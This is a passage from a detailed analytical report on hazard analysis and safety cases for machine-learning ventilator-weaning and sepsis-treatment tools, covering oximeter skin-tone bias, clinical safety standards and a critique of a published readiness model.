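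Payment is already linked to the outcomes these models predict. Both Chi Mei teams note that Taiwan uses their definitions of successful weaning (five days in the respiratory care centre, 48 hours in intensive care) as a basis for government health subsidies. Neither team describes an insurer using the score itself, but one could foreseeably refuse to pay for further days on the ventilator once a patient's score passed 50%, or for rehabilitation if it stayed low. Families accuse the American insurer UnitedHealth of a similar practice in a lawsuit that began in Minnesota in 2023. They say it used an algorithm called nH Predict, which forecasts how long patients will need care, to cut off payment for nursing-home stays. The company denies using it to make coverage decisions.

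### A weaning forecast is not a prognosis

The most serious misuse would be to treat a low weaning score as a reason to withdraw life support. This is foreseeable, and staff at Chi Mei described a step towards it when they told both teams that the dashboards were useful for talking with patients' families. A family that sees "33%" may well mistake it for the chance of survival.

A low score for weaning within three days is weak evidence about whether the patient will ever breathe alone. In Liu and colleagues' data, 1,721 of the 4,172 patients in the second stage did not wean within three days, but 1,067 of these (62%) had weaned by day 11. Weaning failure does not necessarily mean death either. The 210 failures in the respiratory care centre's data include patients who moved to a long-term ward and may have lived there for years, which some people would accept and others would not.

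Liu and colleagues also excluded patients who had signed a do-not-resuscitate order, so there is little reason to assume their model is accurate for patients near the end of life. The other Chi Mei model counts deaths as weaning failures, which could make its predictions self-fulfilling. If doctors withdraw support because of a low score and the patient dies, the death is recorded as a failed weaning. A model retrained on such records would give similar patients even lower scores. Doctors know this problem from treating patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, where a poor early prognosis can lead to the death it predicts. Hospitals could at least keep weaning scores out of discussions about withdrawing treatment and retrain models without data from patients whose treatment was withdrawn.

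### Clinicians under the same pressures

Doctors also extubate early when beds are short, wait too long when they are busy, and give families forecasts that prove wrong. Kelly Malcom's *Removal of ventilator breathing tube is delayed for some patients* reports on University of Michigan research in which one in three patients kept the breathing tube after passing a breathing trial. Some of those delays were necessary, but probably not all. A tool should therefore be judged against real clinicians on a crowded ward, and by that standard an imperfect score could still improve care.

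A comparison of the tool with unaided doctors has to include how the tool affects the doctors who use it. A doctor who gives in to pressure for a bed does so for one patient at a time and usually knows it, but changing the tool's threshold for the same reason affects every patient in the unit. The doctors who follow the new threshold may believe they are acting on medical evidence alone. However, software can record every score, every change of threshold and every decision to overrule the tool. A hospital that reviews those records each month could notice that warnings disappear whenever the unit is full, a pattern that would be much harder to find in doctors' unaided judgments.

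## A hazard analysis carried over from sepsis treatment to weaning

Most of the problems described so far emerged after a system was built or used on a ward. A hazard analysis is meant to find such problems beforehand. The team lists the situations that could harm a patient, traces each one back to its possible causes, and writes testable safety requirements. Safety engineering developed in the space and nuclear industries. Its best-documented use on a learned treatment policy is in sepsis treatment, and much of that work applies to weaning.

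### Six ways to go wrong with a blood-pressure drug

The AI Clinician (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018) is a learned policy that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the University of York, analyses a closely related policy, adapted from another published sepsis policy. Every four hours, this policy chooses one of five doses for each treatment. The reward is 15 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and −15 if not, with smaller rewards for improving organ function and blood lactate. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) reports the same case study in a journal.

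Jia started the analysis from the clinical workflow on the ward. A doctor writes down a dose, sees the policy's recommendation and makes a final decision, and then a nurse gives the drug. Because the doctor writes down a dose before seeing the recommendation, a hospital can later count how often the recommendation turned a right decision into a wrong one.

Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers then went through these steps with a method called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). It supplies guidewords such as "omission", "commission" (doing something unwanted), "late" and "incorrect", and the team asks what each would mean at each step. For vasopressors, this gave six hazards:

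- The patient gets no vasopressor.
- The patient gets one unnecessarily.
- The patient gets the wrong vasopressor.
- A single dose is wrong.
- The dose changes suddenly from one step to the next.
- The drug comes late.

The team left out the guideword "early" because clinicians still disagree about whether earlier vasopressors help.

Jia fully analysed the hazard of a sudden change in dose. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm or cause a stroke. The team traced the hazard back from the patient to the data and found 19 possible causes. Some are unrelated to the software, such as a kinked line or a nurse's calculation error. Others are mix-ups in the patient's data, or a doctor accepting an abrupt recommendation out of automation bias. Five come from the design of the policy: its inputs, its reward, the cost function that training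 minimises, the training settings and the choice of patients.

Each of those five causes became a requirement, under a general requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". Jia counted a change as sudden if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and tested the policy on the records of 2,160 patients. It failed badly, so Jia gave it a new input, the change from the previous dose, and added a penalty to the training objective for recommending changes above that limit.

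| Decisions by | Patients with at least one sudden change | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) | 7.16 |
| Original policy | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Modified policy | 170 (8%) | 8.07 |

The original policy has the highest estimated value, so a team that looked only at reward would have chosen the most dangerous of the three policies. The hazard analysis revealed a fault that off-policy evaluation would have missed, because the reward did not account for how abruptly the dose changed.

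The test also shows how hard it is to write a good requirement. Jia considers "close to clinician practice" satisfied at 8%, although that is nearly three times the clinicians' rate. No number had been set beforehand, and a hospital could reasonably disagree. The target shouldn't be zero, because a collapsing patient may need a large dose at once. The limit of 0.75 also misses some large jumps. The five dose levels have medians of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so a jump from nothing to the top level counts as sudden, but a jump from 0.04 to the top is 0.746 and does not. A policy could therefore pass by giving a trace of the drug first. This probably did not happen, since Jia's graph of the changes shows a general reduction, but the count in the table could not have revealed it. Jia also tested the modified policy on the same patients whose results had prompted the changes, which was a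 less fair test than using new patients.

### Four dangerous decisions by the AI Clinician

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested the AI Clinician itself. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four decisions that clearly give too much or too little treatment. The last column shows how often clinicians made each decision when the situation arose. Central venous pressure is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

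| Situation | Dangerous decision | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and almost no fluid | 53.7% |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose | 37.4% |

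They then subtracted 30 points from the reward wherever a clinician in the training data had made one of these four dangerous decisions, and retrained the policy. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. Over 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 dangerous decisions. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079, and the retrained one recommended 18,929, 12% fewer than clinicians made.

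However, the retrained policy made only 1,150 fewer dangerous recommendations than the original, a reduction of about 6%. A penalty in the reward makes the policy less likely to choose a decision but does not forbid it. All four decisions depend only on recorded pressures, fluids and doses, so a few lines of ordinary code run after the policy could block them all.

Whether blocking would be right depends on how the hazards are defined. Doctors are unlikely to have neglected more than half of the patients with very low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to be less ill, so doctors may have tolerated a low reading in someone who was otherwise well. Some patients near the end of life probably also remained in the data despite attempts to exclude them. Doctors also sometimes keep blood pressure high deliberately, for instance after certain brain haemorrhages.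 They therefore need a way to overrule a hard block and record the reason.

### ISO 14971, DCB0129 and DCB0160

Three standards specify who should carry out such an analysis and what they should record. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, applies to the manufacturer. Its 2019 edition defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The manufacturer states the intended use and foreseeable misuse, decides in advance which risks are acceptable, estimates and reduces each risk, and keeps monitoring the product once it is on sale. The standard ranks design changes first among ways to reduce risk, followed by protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and training. Withholding a weaning score from excluded patients therefore ranks well above putting a warning in the manual.

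DCB0129 and DCB0160 are English standards for health IT in the National Health Service (NHS), and the versions described here date from 2018. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital that puts the system into use. Each organisation appoints a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer, keeps a hazard log and writes a clinical safety case report. This division suits a learned policy because the manufacturer knows which patients the training records covered, but only the hospital knows which oximeters it owns, how long its laboratory takes at night and who is on the ward then.

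Jia used the severity scale from DCB0160 to rate the sudden dose change as considerable to major. In the usual NHS scheme, a team combines one of five severity levels with one of five likelihood levels to get a risk score from 1 to 5. Jia also points out that such standards are designed for explicitly programmed software. An engineer can trace a wrong dose in ordinary software to a faulty line of code, but in a learned policy the cause may be an omitted input or a group of patients missing from the records. The sepsis work suggests that the standards' steps still apply to learned software, but they do not specify how many patients a test needs or how closely a policy must match clinicians' decisions.

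### The hazards of a weaning adviser

The adviser in this example and the limits in its requirements are invented. A real team would set those limits with its own clinicians.

It is intended to advise intensive care doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists on adults who have been on a ventilator for more than 24 hours through a tube in the mouth or nose. It can suggest an SBT, an assessment for extubation after a passed trial, or a small change in sedation, or it can display "no advice". It does not control the ventilator or a drug pump. It is not intended for patients with a tracheostomy, severe muscle weakness, an earlier failed extubation in the same stay or a plan to withdraw life support, or for use by bed managers or insurers. As in Jia's design, clinicians record their own view before they see the advice.

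The same guidewords apply to weaning, but their importance changes. The worst hazard in weaning is advice to extubate a patient who is not ready, which falls under "early", a guideword the sepsis team left out. "Late" and "omission" cover missed readiness, "incorrect" covers an unsafe sedation change, and "commission" covers advice for a patient who should get none. Faulty data and software that has stopped working can each cause any of these hazards, so each has its own row.

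| Hazard | Cause | Harm | Control | Testable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extubation advice | Records lack cough strength and mucus | Reintubation, sometimes death | Staff enter cough, mucus and SBT result first | No extubation advice if any entry is missing, unfavourable or over 4 hours old | Software tests of every combination; expert review of silent running |
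| Missed readiness | Policy copies late weaning in its training records | Pneumonia, weaker muscles, extra days on the ventilator | The unit's daily screen continues regardless | At least 90% of patients who pass the daily screen get SBT advice that day | Silent running beside trained screeners |
| Unsafe sedation change | Few similar doses in the records | Agitation and a pulled-out tube, or prolonged unconsciousness | Fixed limit outside the policy; nurse confirms | No advice to change a dose by more than 25% in 4 hours | Replay of old records and extreme invented cases |
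| Stale or missing data | Loose sensor, late laboratory result, filled-in value | Advice for a condition that has passed | Screen gives the age of each value | No advice if saturation is over 5 minutes old or blood gas over 4 hours | Tests that delay, delete and freeze each input |
| Advice for an excluded patient | Missing or late entry, such as a new tracheostomy | Extubation too early, or needless delay | Software checks exclusions before each calculation | No advice for any test patient in an excluded group | Test records for each group, including changes during a stay |
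| Silent failure | Program stops but old advice stays on the screen | Staff trust advice that no longer applies | Separate timer clears the screen | Advice disappears and an alert appears within 2 minutes | Deliberate shutdowns of server, network and display |

The sedation row is closest to the sepsis work. Sudden dose changes are visible in the recommendations themselves, so a tester can count them in old records without knowing how the patients fared. Old records cannot show in the same way whether extubation advice was premature. The extubation requirement therefore covers what staff must check before the advice can appear, but it cannot guarantee that they check well. The software would accept "strong cough" from a busy nurse who clicks it every morning without checking, and only a bedside audit would reveal the problem.

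The manufacturer also has to limit how often the adviser calls unready patients ready, because an adviser that recommended an SBT for every patient every day would perfectly meet the requirement for missed readiness. Meeting that requirement would show only that the adviser is not clearly worse than the daily screen, not that it is better.

Several controls in the table work by withholding advice. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2023) sets a similar requirement for an artificial pancreas, which predicts a diabetic patient's blood glucose and gives insulin automatically. The controller must "interrupt in a safe way if trustworthy control is not guaranteed". This is difficult with insulin because stopping the pump also affects the patient. A weaning adviser can safely show no advice, provided that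 the unit still does its daily screen. If staff have dropped the screen because the adviser seemed to make it unnecessary, nobody is checking whether patients are ready for weaning when the display is blank. The hospital's own analysis under DCB0160 should therefore treat the loss of the daily screen as a hazard.

Bagheri and colleagues also require that blood glucose always stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL. No controller can guarantee that, because the patient may eat an unannounced meal. In weaning, "No patient shall need reintubation" would be the same kind of requirement. It states a goal for the patient, which a tester cannot use to pass or fail the software.

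Controls can also work against each other. If the adviser withholds advice when the last blood gas is more than four hours old, it will make fewer premature recommendations but miss more patients who are ready at night, when staff take fewer samples. Staff may respond by drawing more blood. A team has to add a new entry to the hazard log for each of these side effects.

### A pulse oximeter that reads too high

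The table gives each hazard one line, but a full analysis of a single cause is much longer. For example, the adviser might require an oxygen saturation above 90%, as the usual readiness criteria do, and take the reading from a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines two wavelengths of light through a finger and estimates how much of the blood's haemoglobin carries oxygen. The reference method measures saturation in a sample of arterial blood.

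Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, compared oximeter readings with true oxygen saturation in 903 ventilated patients in 24 English intensive care units. They tested five oximeter models and measured skin tone with an optical instrument, whereas many earlier studies had relied on ethnicity. At the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin.

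Even a difference this small matters near a threshold. Martin and colleagues counted how often the oximeter displayed more than 94% when the blood sample's true saturation was 92% or less. With the worst oximeter model, this happened in 62% of readings for dark skin and 27% for light skin. The gap was smaller for the other models, down to about five percentage points. False alarms, in which the oximeter read too low, were more common in patients with light skin, so an adviser that relied on these readings would tend to delay weaning for light-skinned patients who were ready.

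The five models were cheap fingertip devices that the NHS had supplied for home use during the covid-19 pandemic. Martin and colleagues did not test the hospital monitors attached to the same patients. They cite a study of a critical care oximeter that also found considerable overestimation in patients with darker skin, but the study had only 12 patients. A hospital monitor is therefore likely to have an error in the same direction, but the hospital would have to measure its size.

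Imagine two men on the same ventilator settings, both with a true saturation of 89%. The oximeter displays 90% for the man with light skin and 91% for the man with dark skin. Only the second man meets the criterion, although neither should.

Leaving ethnicity out of the model would not prevent unequal treatment, because the error is already in the saturation reading when the model receives it. The model would treat every reading of 91% alike, even though 91% means a lower true saturation in one group than in the other. The same problem occurs in diagnosing sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens at night. According to *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), a scoring rule based on oxygen readings identified roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events detected from airflow in Black participants than in white ones.

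In weaning, the error also affects the oxygen setting and can affect the reward. Staff who see a reassuring saturation turn down the inspired oxygen, and the lower setting then looks like a second sign of recovery. The reward for the 2017 weaning policy counted a recorded saturation of at least 88% as adequate, so training would have scored some patients with low blood oxygen as doing well. An evaluation on the same records would miss the error because it would rely on the same readings.

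Adding ethnicity to the model would allow only a rough average correction, because skin tone varies widely within every ethnic group and the 2017 policy used only the categories "white" and "non-white". The size of the error also depends on the oximeter model and the true saturation, so a correction learned with one hospital's devices could be wrong at another.

Regulators have done little to remove the error at its source. The international standard for oximeters, which is under revision, requires data from only ten people and has no requirement on skin tone. The FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposes that manufacturers test at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, but the agency marks it as non-binding and not for implementation. The FDA expects that some oximeters already on sale could meet the new criteria, and intends to review updated labels for them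 within 30 days. The draft is still not final, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is only a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

Voluntary advice has had limited effect before. The FDA recommended testing on diverse skin tones in 2013, but an analysis reported by Sleep Review found that only 25% of FDA clearance summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour. The new draft may also be too lenient. Martin and colleagues note that it would accept a difference of 1.5 percentage points between light and dark skin in this range of saturation. That is about the largest difference they found, so a hospital could buy a compliant oximeter and still get readings that differ by skin tone.

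The adviser's designers can control the hazard without waiting for better oximeters. The most direct way is to let the adviser suggest extubation only if an arterial sample from the past four hours has a measured saturation above 90%. Asking for a sample only when the oximeter reading is borderline, say 91% to 94%, would require fewer samples, but it would miss every low saturation that the oximeter reads as above 94%. The worst oximeter model in the English study made this error for most of the low saturations in patients with dark skin. A hospital should use this second rule only if it has tested its own monitors.

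Two tests could provide evidence. The first needs only old records. The testers lower every oximeter reading by two percentage points and count how many patients the policy switches from "ready" to "not ready". For these patients, a plausible sensor error would change the advice. A policy that ignored saturation would pass, so the testers also have to check that it reacts to readings that are plainly too low.

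The second test compares the adviser's mistakes in patients with light and dark skin, using blood samples as the reference. Suppose the adviser labels as ready 10% of light-skinned patients with low saturation, and the testers want an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 20% in dark-skinned patients. They need about 200 patients with truly low saturation in each group. In the English study, 16% of blood samples showed a saturation of 92% or below, so with one sample per patient, they would need to recruit about 1,250 patients in each group. A validation cohort of a few hundred patients could easily miss a doubling of the error rate.

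### Barriers that fail together

Jia drew the controls for the sudden dose change as a bow-tie diagram, with the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and the harms on the right. Barriers, such as a pump alarm or a doctor's check, are marked on the lines between them. It is easy to see in the diagram when a cause has no barrier, but harder to see how much protection several barriers give together.

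Suppose the adviser screens 1,000 patients, of whom 150 are not ready for extubation. If it recognises 86% of the unready patients (its specificity), it wrongly calls the other 21 ready. A bedside check that stops 80% of these errors lets about four through. If staff come to rely on the adviser and their check stops only 50%, 10 or 11 get through, which is two and a half times as many with the same software.

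These figures are assumptions, and 80% may be too high. In the simulated ward at Imperial College, doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, but those doses were deliberately extreme.

In WEAN SAFE, 29.5% of reintubated patients died in intensive care. If every unready patient who passes the check needs reintubation, about one patient would die per 1,000 screened with the strong check, and about three with the weak one. The true numbers are probably lower, because failed extubation causes only some of those deaths. The team can base its likelihood rating on these estimates, but they depend on how staff behave. A manufacturer that rates the risk using the strong check should therefore require hospitals to measure whether their check remains strong.

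The adviser compares more favourably with care without it. If clinicians assessed all 150 unready patients themselves and stopped 80%, 30 would get through. With the adviser screening patients first, even the weakened check lets far fewer through. But this assumes one calculation per patient. If the adviser calculates four times a day and its errors are independent, the chance that it classifies an unready patient as ready at least once is 1 − 0.86⁴, or 45%. It would then wrongly flag 68 of the 150, and a check that stops half of them would let 34 through, slightly more than clinicians alone. Real errors would tend to recur in the same patients, so the number wrongly flagged should lie between 21 and 68. The manufacturer should therefore state specificity per patient per day rather than per calculation.

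The adviser also has to be right about the other 850 patients, who are ready. If it classifies 90% of them correctly, it wrongly advises staff to wait for the remaining 85.

Multiplying the failure rates of two barriers is correct only if they fail for unrelated reasons. In general,

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails *when the first has failed*

The oximeter can make both barriers fail at once. Suppose six of the 21 wrong recommendations come from readings that are too high. A nurse who checks the advice by looking at the monitor sees the same reading, so this check may stop only 20% of those six errors, while still stopping 80% of the other 15:

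| Source of the wrong advice | Patients | Get past the bedside check | Get past a blood sample as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oximeter reads too high | 6 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Other causes | 15 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 21 | 7.8 | 3.5 |

The last column assumes that the blood sample catches 90% of the oximeter errors and none of the others. Without it, nearly eight patients get past the checks instead of four, more than half of them because of oximeter errors, so the extra risk falls mainly on patients with darker skin. A second nurse looking at the same monitor would hardly change this. The blood sample helps because it measures oxygen in a different way. It can't detect a weak cough, so someone at the bedside has to ask the patient to cough.

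## The York readiness model and its partial safety case

Safety engineers use a safety case to show that a finished system meets the requirements produced by a hazard analysis. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Yan Jia, whose thesis analysed the sepsis policy, also built a weaning model with colleagues and published part of a safety case for it. The model predicts readiness for extubation and does not learn from a reward, so a safety case for a learned policy would need several more claims.

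### Hourly predictions from 25 features

*Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jia, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which researchers at York and Glasgow developed with Bradford Royal Infirmary. Every hour, it predicts whether the patient will be ready for extubation within the next hour. Its 25 features include age, ethnicity, vital signs, blood gases, sedation level, ventilator mode and settings, and the result of any SBT. The researchers want it to prompt clinicians to start an SBT or to extubate.

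The model is a convolutional neural network, which passes its input through several layers of small filters. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 means the patient should stay on the ventilator. The network receives only the current hour's values. If the man with pneumonia needs 40% oxygen today after 60% yesterday, and another patient needs 40% after 30%, the network receives the same oxygen value for both, even though the first is recovering and the second is getting worse.

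The records came from MIMIC-III, and the group used about a quarter of the ventilated admissions:

| Reason for exclusion | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| (all admissions with invasive ventilation) | | 8,860 |
| Under 18, or not successfully discharged | 1,532 | 7,328 |
| A feature missing throughout, or plainly wrong | 4,643 | 2,685 |
| Extubation failure within 48 hours | 249 | 2,436 |
| Less than eight hours of ventilation | 137 | 2,299 |

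The group excluded more than half of all admissions because of missing values. As with IntelliLung, this filter probably favours patients who were ill enough to need many tests. Where a patient had some values for a feature, the group filled each gap with the previous value or, if there was none, with the next one. If staff took the first blood gas at 10 a.m., the data for the hours before it contain a result that nobody had yet.

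The group trained the network on 1,839 admissions, tuned it on 229 and tested it on the remaining 231. It was right in 86% of test hours, with an AUC of 0.94.

### Learning when clinicians extubate

Like the Taichung model, the network learned to predict when clinicians had extubated their patients. If staff extubated the man with pneumonia a day after he became ready, the hours in between are labelled "not ready". The network is marked correct for each of those hours in which it advises leaving the tube in, so a perfect score would require it to reproduce every unnecessary delay.

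Two of the features, ventilator mode and the SBT result, also partly reflect a decision already under way, because staff who plan to extubate switch the patient to a supportive mode and run an SBT. If he passes at 9:30, they will probably extubate him soon, so a prediction at 10:00 that he is ready adds little. A model meant as a final check before extubation should use the SBT result, but a model meant to prompt an SBT has to detect readiness before anyone has tested for it. The group could measure how well its model does this by scoring only the hours before each patient's first SBT, but it reports no such test.

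Another reason to doubt that the 86% measures foresight is that the hourly records continue until the last time staff noted a ventilator mode, so they include non-invasive ventilation through a mask after extubation. Jia and colleagues do not report how many hours belong to each class. However, if their precision and recall are averages over the two classes, the scores of all six methods they compared are consistent with a test set in which the smaller class makes up about 27% of hours. Always choosing the larger class would then be right about 73% of the time.

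Many of the "ready" hours probably come after extubation, when the ventilator mode reveals the label. If only the last hour before extubation counted as "ready", a 27% share of "ready" hours would mean that patients had spent less than four hours on the ventilator on average, but the group had removed everyone with less than eight hours. The group may instead have rebalanced the data. A breakdown of the score by hour would show which explanation is correct.

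### Leaving out the failed extubations

The group removed the 249 patients who had to be reintubated within 48 hours because some of them had probably come off the ventilator too early. A network that learns from clinicians' timing would learn those mistakes too. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) tried to test this concern in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*. They trained one network with the failures and one without, and overall accuracy hardly differed. They then randomly picked a test case on which the two networks disagreed. The network trained without the failures predicted that the patient would stay intubated, which matched what staff had done, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off the ventilator.

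To find out why, they used influence functions, which estimate how a model's error on one test case would change if a particular training record counted slightly more. This avoids retraining the model once for every record. The estimate is

I = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where L is the loss (the size of the error), z is the training record, ∇L is the rate at which the loss changes as the model's parameters change, and H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around its minimum. As an invented example with a single parameter, let ∇L be 0.4 for the training record and −0.5 for the test case, and let H be 2. Then I = 0.5 × ½ × 0.4 = 0.1. The result is positive, so giving this record more weight would increase the error on the test case. The record is harmful for that prediction.

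Three of the 15 most harmful records came from patients whose extubation had failed. Among the most influential records from such patients, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues took this as support for excluding these patients' records.

The evidence is weak. Patients with failed extubations made up about 10% of the combined group, so one or two of any 15 records should come from them by chance. If all patients contributed the same number of records, there would be an 18% chance that three or more did. A single case also cannot show which network is better, because whenever two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. To compare the networks, the researchers would need to count how often each was right across all their disagreements.

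The exclusion also creates a more serious safety problem. The group removed the failed extubations before dividing the patients, so the test data contain none. The 86% and the AUC of 0.94 therefore describe only patients whose extubation went well. If the network had called all 249 excluded patients ready just before their failed extubations, its scores would be the same. The scores do not measure the risk that the network will advise extubation too early, which is the worst hazard of a weaning adviser.

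The group could keep the failures out of training and still use them as a separate test. The 249 patients whose extubations failed had complete records, so the group could run the network on the hour before each failure. If it advised waiting in 60% of those hours but in only 15% of the hours before successful extubations, it would have detected a danger that clinicians missed. The margin of error on the 60% figure would be about ±6 percentage points. Some extubations fail because of something that happens afterwards, so no model could reach 100%.

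### What the explanations describe

A neural network has too many parameters for a clinician to read, so the group added two kinds of explanation. One, feature importance, ranks the input features by how much they contribute to the output. The group calculated it with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's output for a patient with its output for a reference input and divides the difference among the features. The five features with the highest average importance across the dataset were sedation level, inspired oxygen, ventilator mode, peak airway pressure and PEEP. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero.

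Clinicians would expect this ranking, and it would have revealed a network that relied on something absurd. But the scores depend on the reference, for which the group set every feature to its lowest value in the data. A feature therefore scores zero for any patient who also has the lowest value. In the published example, a woman was taking no breaths of her own, so her spontaneous breathing rate scored zero, even though the absence of spontaneous breaths is one of the best clinical reasons to leave the tube in. Averages can also hide the effect of a feature that raises the output for some patients and lowers it for others. Because of errors like the pulse oximeter's, a near-zero score for ethnicity does not rule out unequal treatment.

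Counterfactual explanations describe how the input would have to differ to change the model's answer. The woman in the example was 78, lightly sedated, on a controlled ventilator mode with 100% oxygen and a PEEP of 10 cmH2O, and had no SBT result. The network's output was 0.93, which meant she should stay intubated. In the counterfactual version, inspired oxygen is 40%, PEEP is 5 and she has passed an SBT. She is also fully alert, takes 24 spontaneous breaths a minute and is on a supportive mode, with a slightly lower heart rate, airway pressure and arterial oxygen. The output falls to 0.17, which means she is ready for extubation.

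A clinician who treated these changes as instructions could harm her. On pure oxygen, her arterial oxygen pressure was 124 mmHg, which is low for that setting and a sign of badly damaged lungs. If her lungs stayed the same, turning the oxygen down to 40% would reduce the pressure to roughly 0.4 × 124 = 50 mmHg, which is dangerous. The counterfactual gives 118 mmHg because it describes a woman whose lungs have recovered, and changing the oxygen setting does not make them recover. The search method looks for inputs that change the network's answer, without modelling how one measurement affects another. Clinicians could make the same mistake with Chi Mei's interactive page.

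The group's descriptions differ on this point. In 2021, they suggested that the example could help clinicians identify ways to make the patient ready. A year later, Jia and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the model does not directly recommend a course of action, and that clinicians should form a plan from their own knowledge. Tom Lawton, the intensive care consultant on the team, says in the University of York's *Who decides when AI is safe enough?* that counterfactuals sometimes prompt him to think about how to get a patient to the desired state. An experienced doctor can use them this way, by asking why the woman still needs 100% oxygen, but a tired junior doctor may just turn the oxygen down.

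### The 2022 argument, goal by goal

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts how British nuclear regulators adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and how other industries followed after disasters of their own. With safety cases, a regulator sets the goals, and the company that knows the system best has to argue that the system meets them.

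Jia and colleagues drew their argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard type of diagram. Rectangles contain goals, which are claims that need support. A goal branches into narrower goals, and a slanted box can state the strategy for dividing it. Circles at the bottom refer to evidence. A diamond marks a goal that still needs work, so readers can see the gaps.

The top goal is that the network meets its safety requirement, "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". The argument then goes through the phases of development:

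| Goal | Evidence | State of the branch |
|---|---|---|
| The data are in the right format, complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | None given here | Undeveloped |
| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | The network's AUC is higher than that of simpler methods | Developed |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions support leaving out failed extubations | Partly developed |
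| The software is technically correct | None given here | Undeveloped |
| Performance is good enough | AUC of 0.923 | Developed |
| Predictions rest on valid clinical factors | The importance ranking fits a published weaning checklist and clinicians' opinions | Developed |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Partly developed |

The first difficulty is that the requirement doesn't define "timely" with a number, so no result could show that the network had failed. A testable version would limit both premature and late calls, for example by requiring the network to call at most 5% of patients ready in the hour before a failed extubation, and to recognise within four hours at least 90% of those who pass the daily screen. The AUC (slightly lower than in 2021) cannot show that the network meets either limit, because it measures ranking, not timing.

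The case for choosing a neural network also looks weaker than the AUCs suggest, because those of the rival models may have been miscalculated. Jia and colleagues write that developers should prefer an interpretable model if it performs about as well. Logistic regression is interpretable because it adds up the features with fixed weights that anyone can read. In the 2021 comparison, its AUC was 0.83 and the network's was 0.94. But an AUC has to be calculated from a model's probabilities, and if an analyst uses its yes-or-no answers instead, the AUC shrinks to the average of the two classes' hit rates. For all five rival methods, the published AUC is within 0.01 of the published recall, which is what this mistake would produce. The network's AUC is 0.94, while its recall is 0.86.

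If that is what happened, recall is the fairer comparison, and the network's recall is only slightly higher than logistic regression's (86% against 84%). A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has slightly higher accuracy than the network (87% against 86%). The group has published its code, so someone could quickly check what happened. If the gap is two points, the group's own rule would favour logistic regression, and much of the rest of the argument, which is about explaining a network that people can't interpret, would be unnecessary.

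To assess robustness, the group generated three counterfactuals for the same 78-year-old woman. Each changed at least five features to alter the prediction, which they interpret as robustness for this one patient. They mark the goal as incomplete because many more patients would need testing. Three examples also cannot establish the minimum number of changes, since a wider search might have found a counterfactual with fewer. In the nine-feature counterfactual described above, restoring arterial oxygen to its original value moved the output only from 0.168 to 0.169, so changing it had been unnecessary.

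The other two counterfactuals are more worrying because the network classifies the woman as ready, with outputs of 0.44 and 0.36, while she is still on 100% oxygen and taking no breaths of her own. No clinician would extubate such a patient. The input contradicts itself, since she could not have passed an SBT in this state, but contradictory entries occur in hospital records when someone charts a result for the wrong patient. Inspired oxygen ranks second in importance, and the safety argument includes this as evidence of sound clinical reasoning. The ranking shows that the network uses the feature, but not that it uses it safely. A fixed rule blocking any "ready" output above 50% oxygen would remove this hazard.

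Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient to assure safety. They add that their evidence does not justify using the network on patients, and that clinical trials will often be necessary. They quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that an explanation added afterwards "must be wrong" somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, it could replace the model. There is no agreed way to measure how good an explanation is, and published tests of the same methods have produced different results.

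Hospitals have little guidance on how to use such explanations. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) notes that existing frameworks offer no consistent way to build transparency into the safety case or hazard log that the English standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 require. For the woman on 100% oxygen, a hospital could usefully enter the two disturbing counterfactuals in the hazard log as a possible cause of premature extubation, with the fixed oxygen limit as the control.

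### What a learned policy would add

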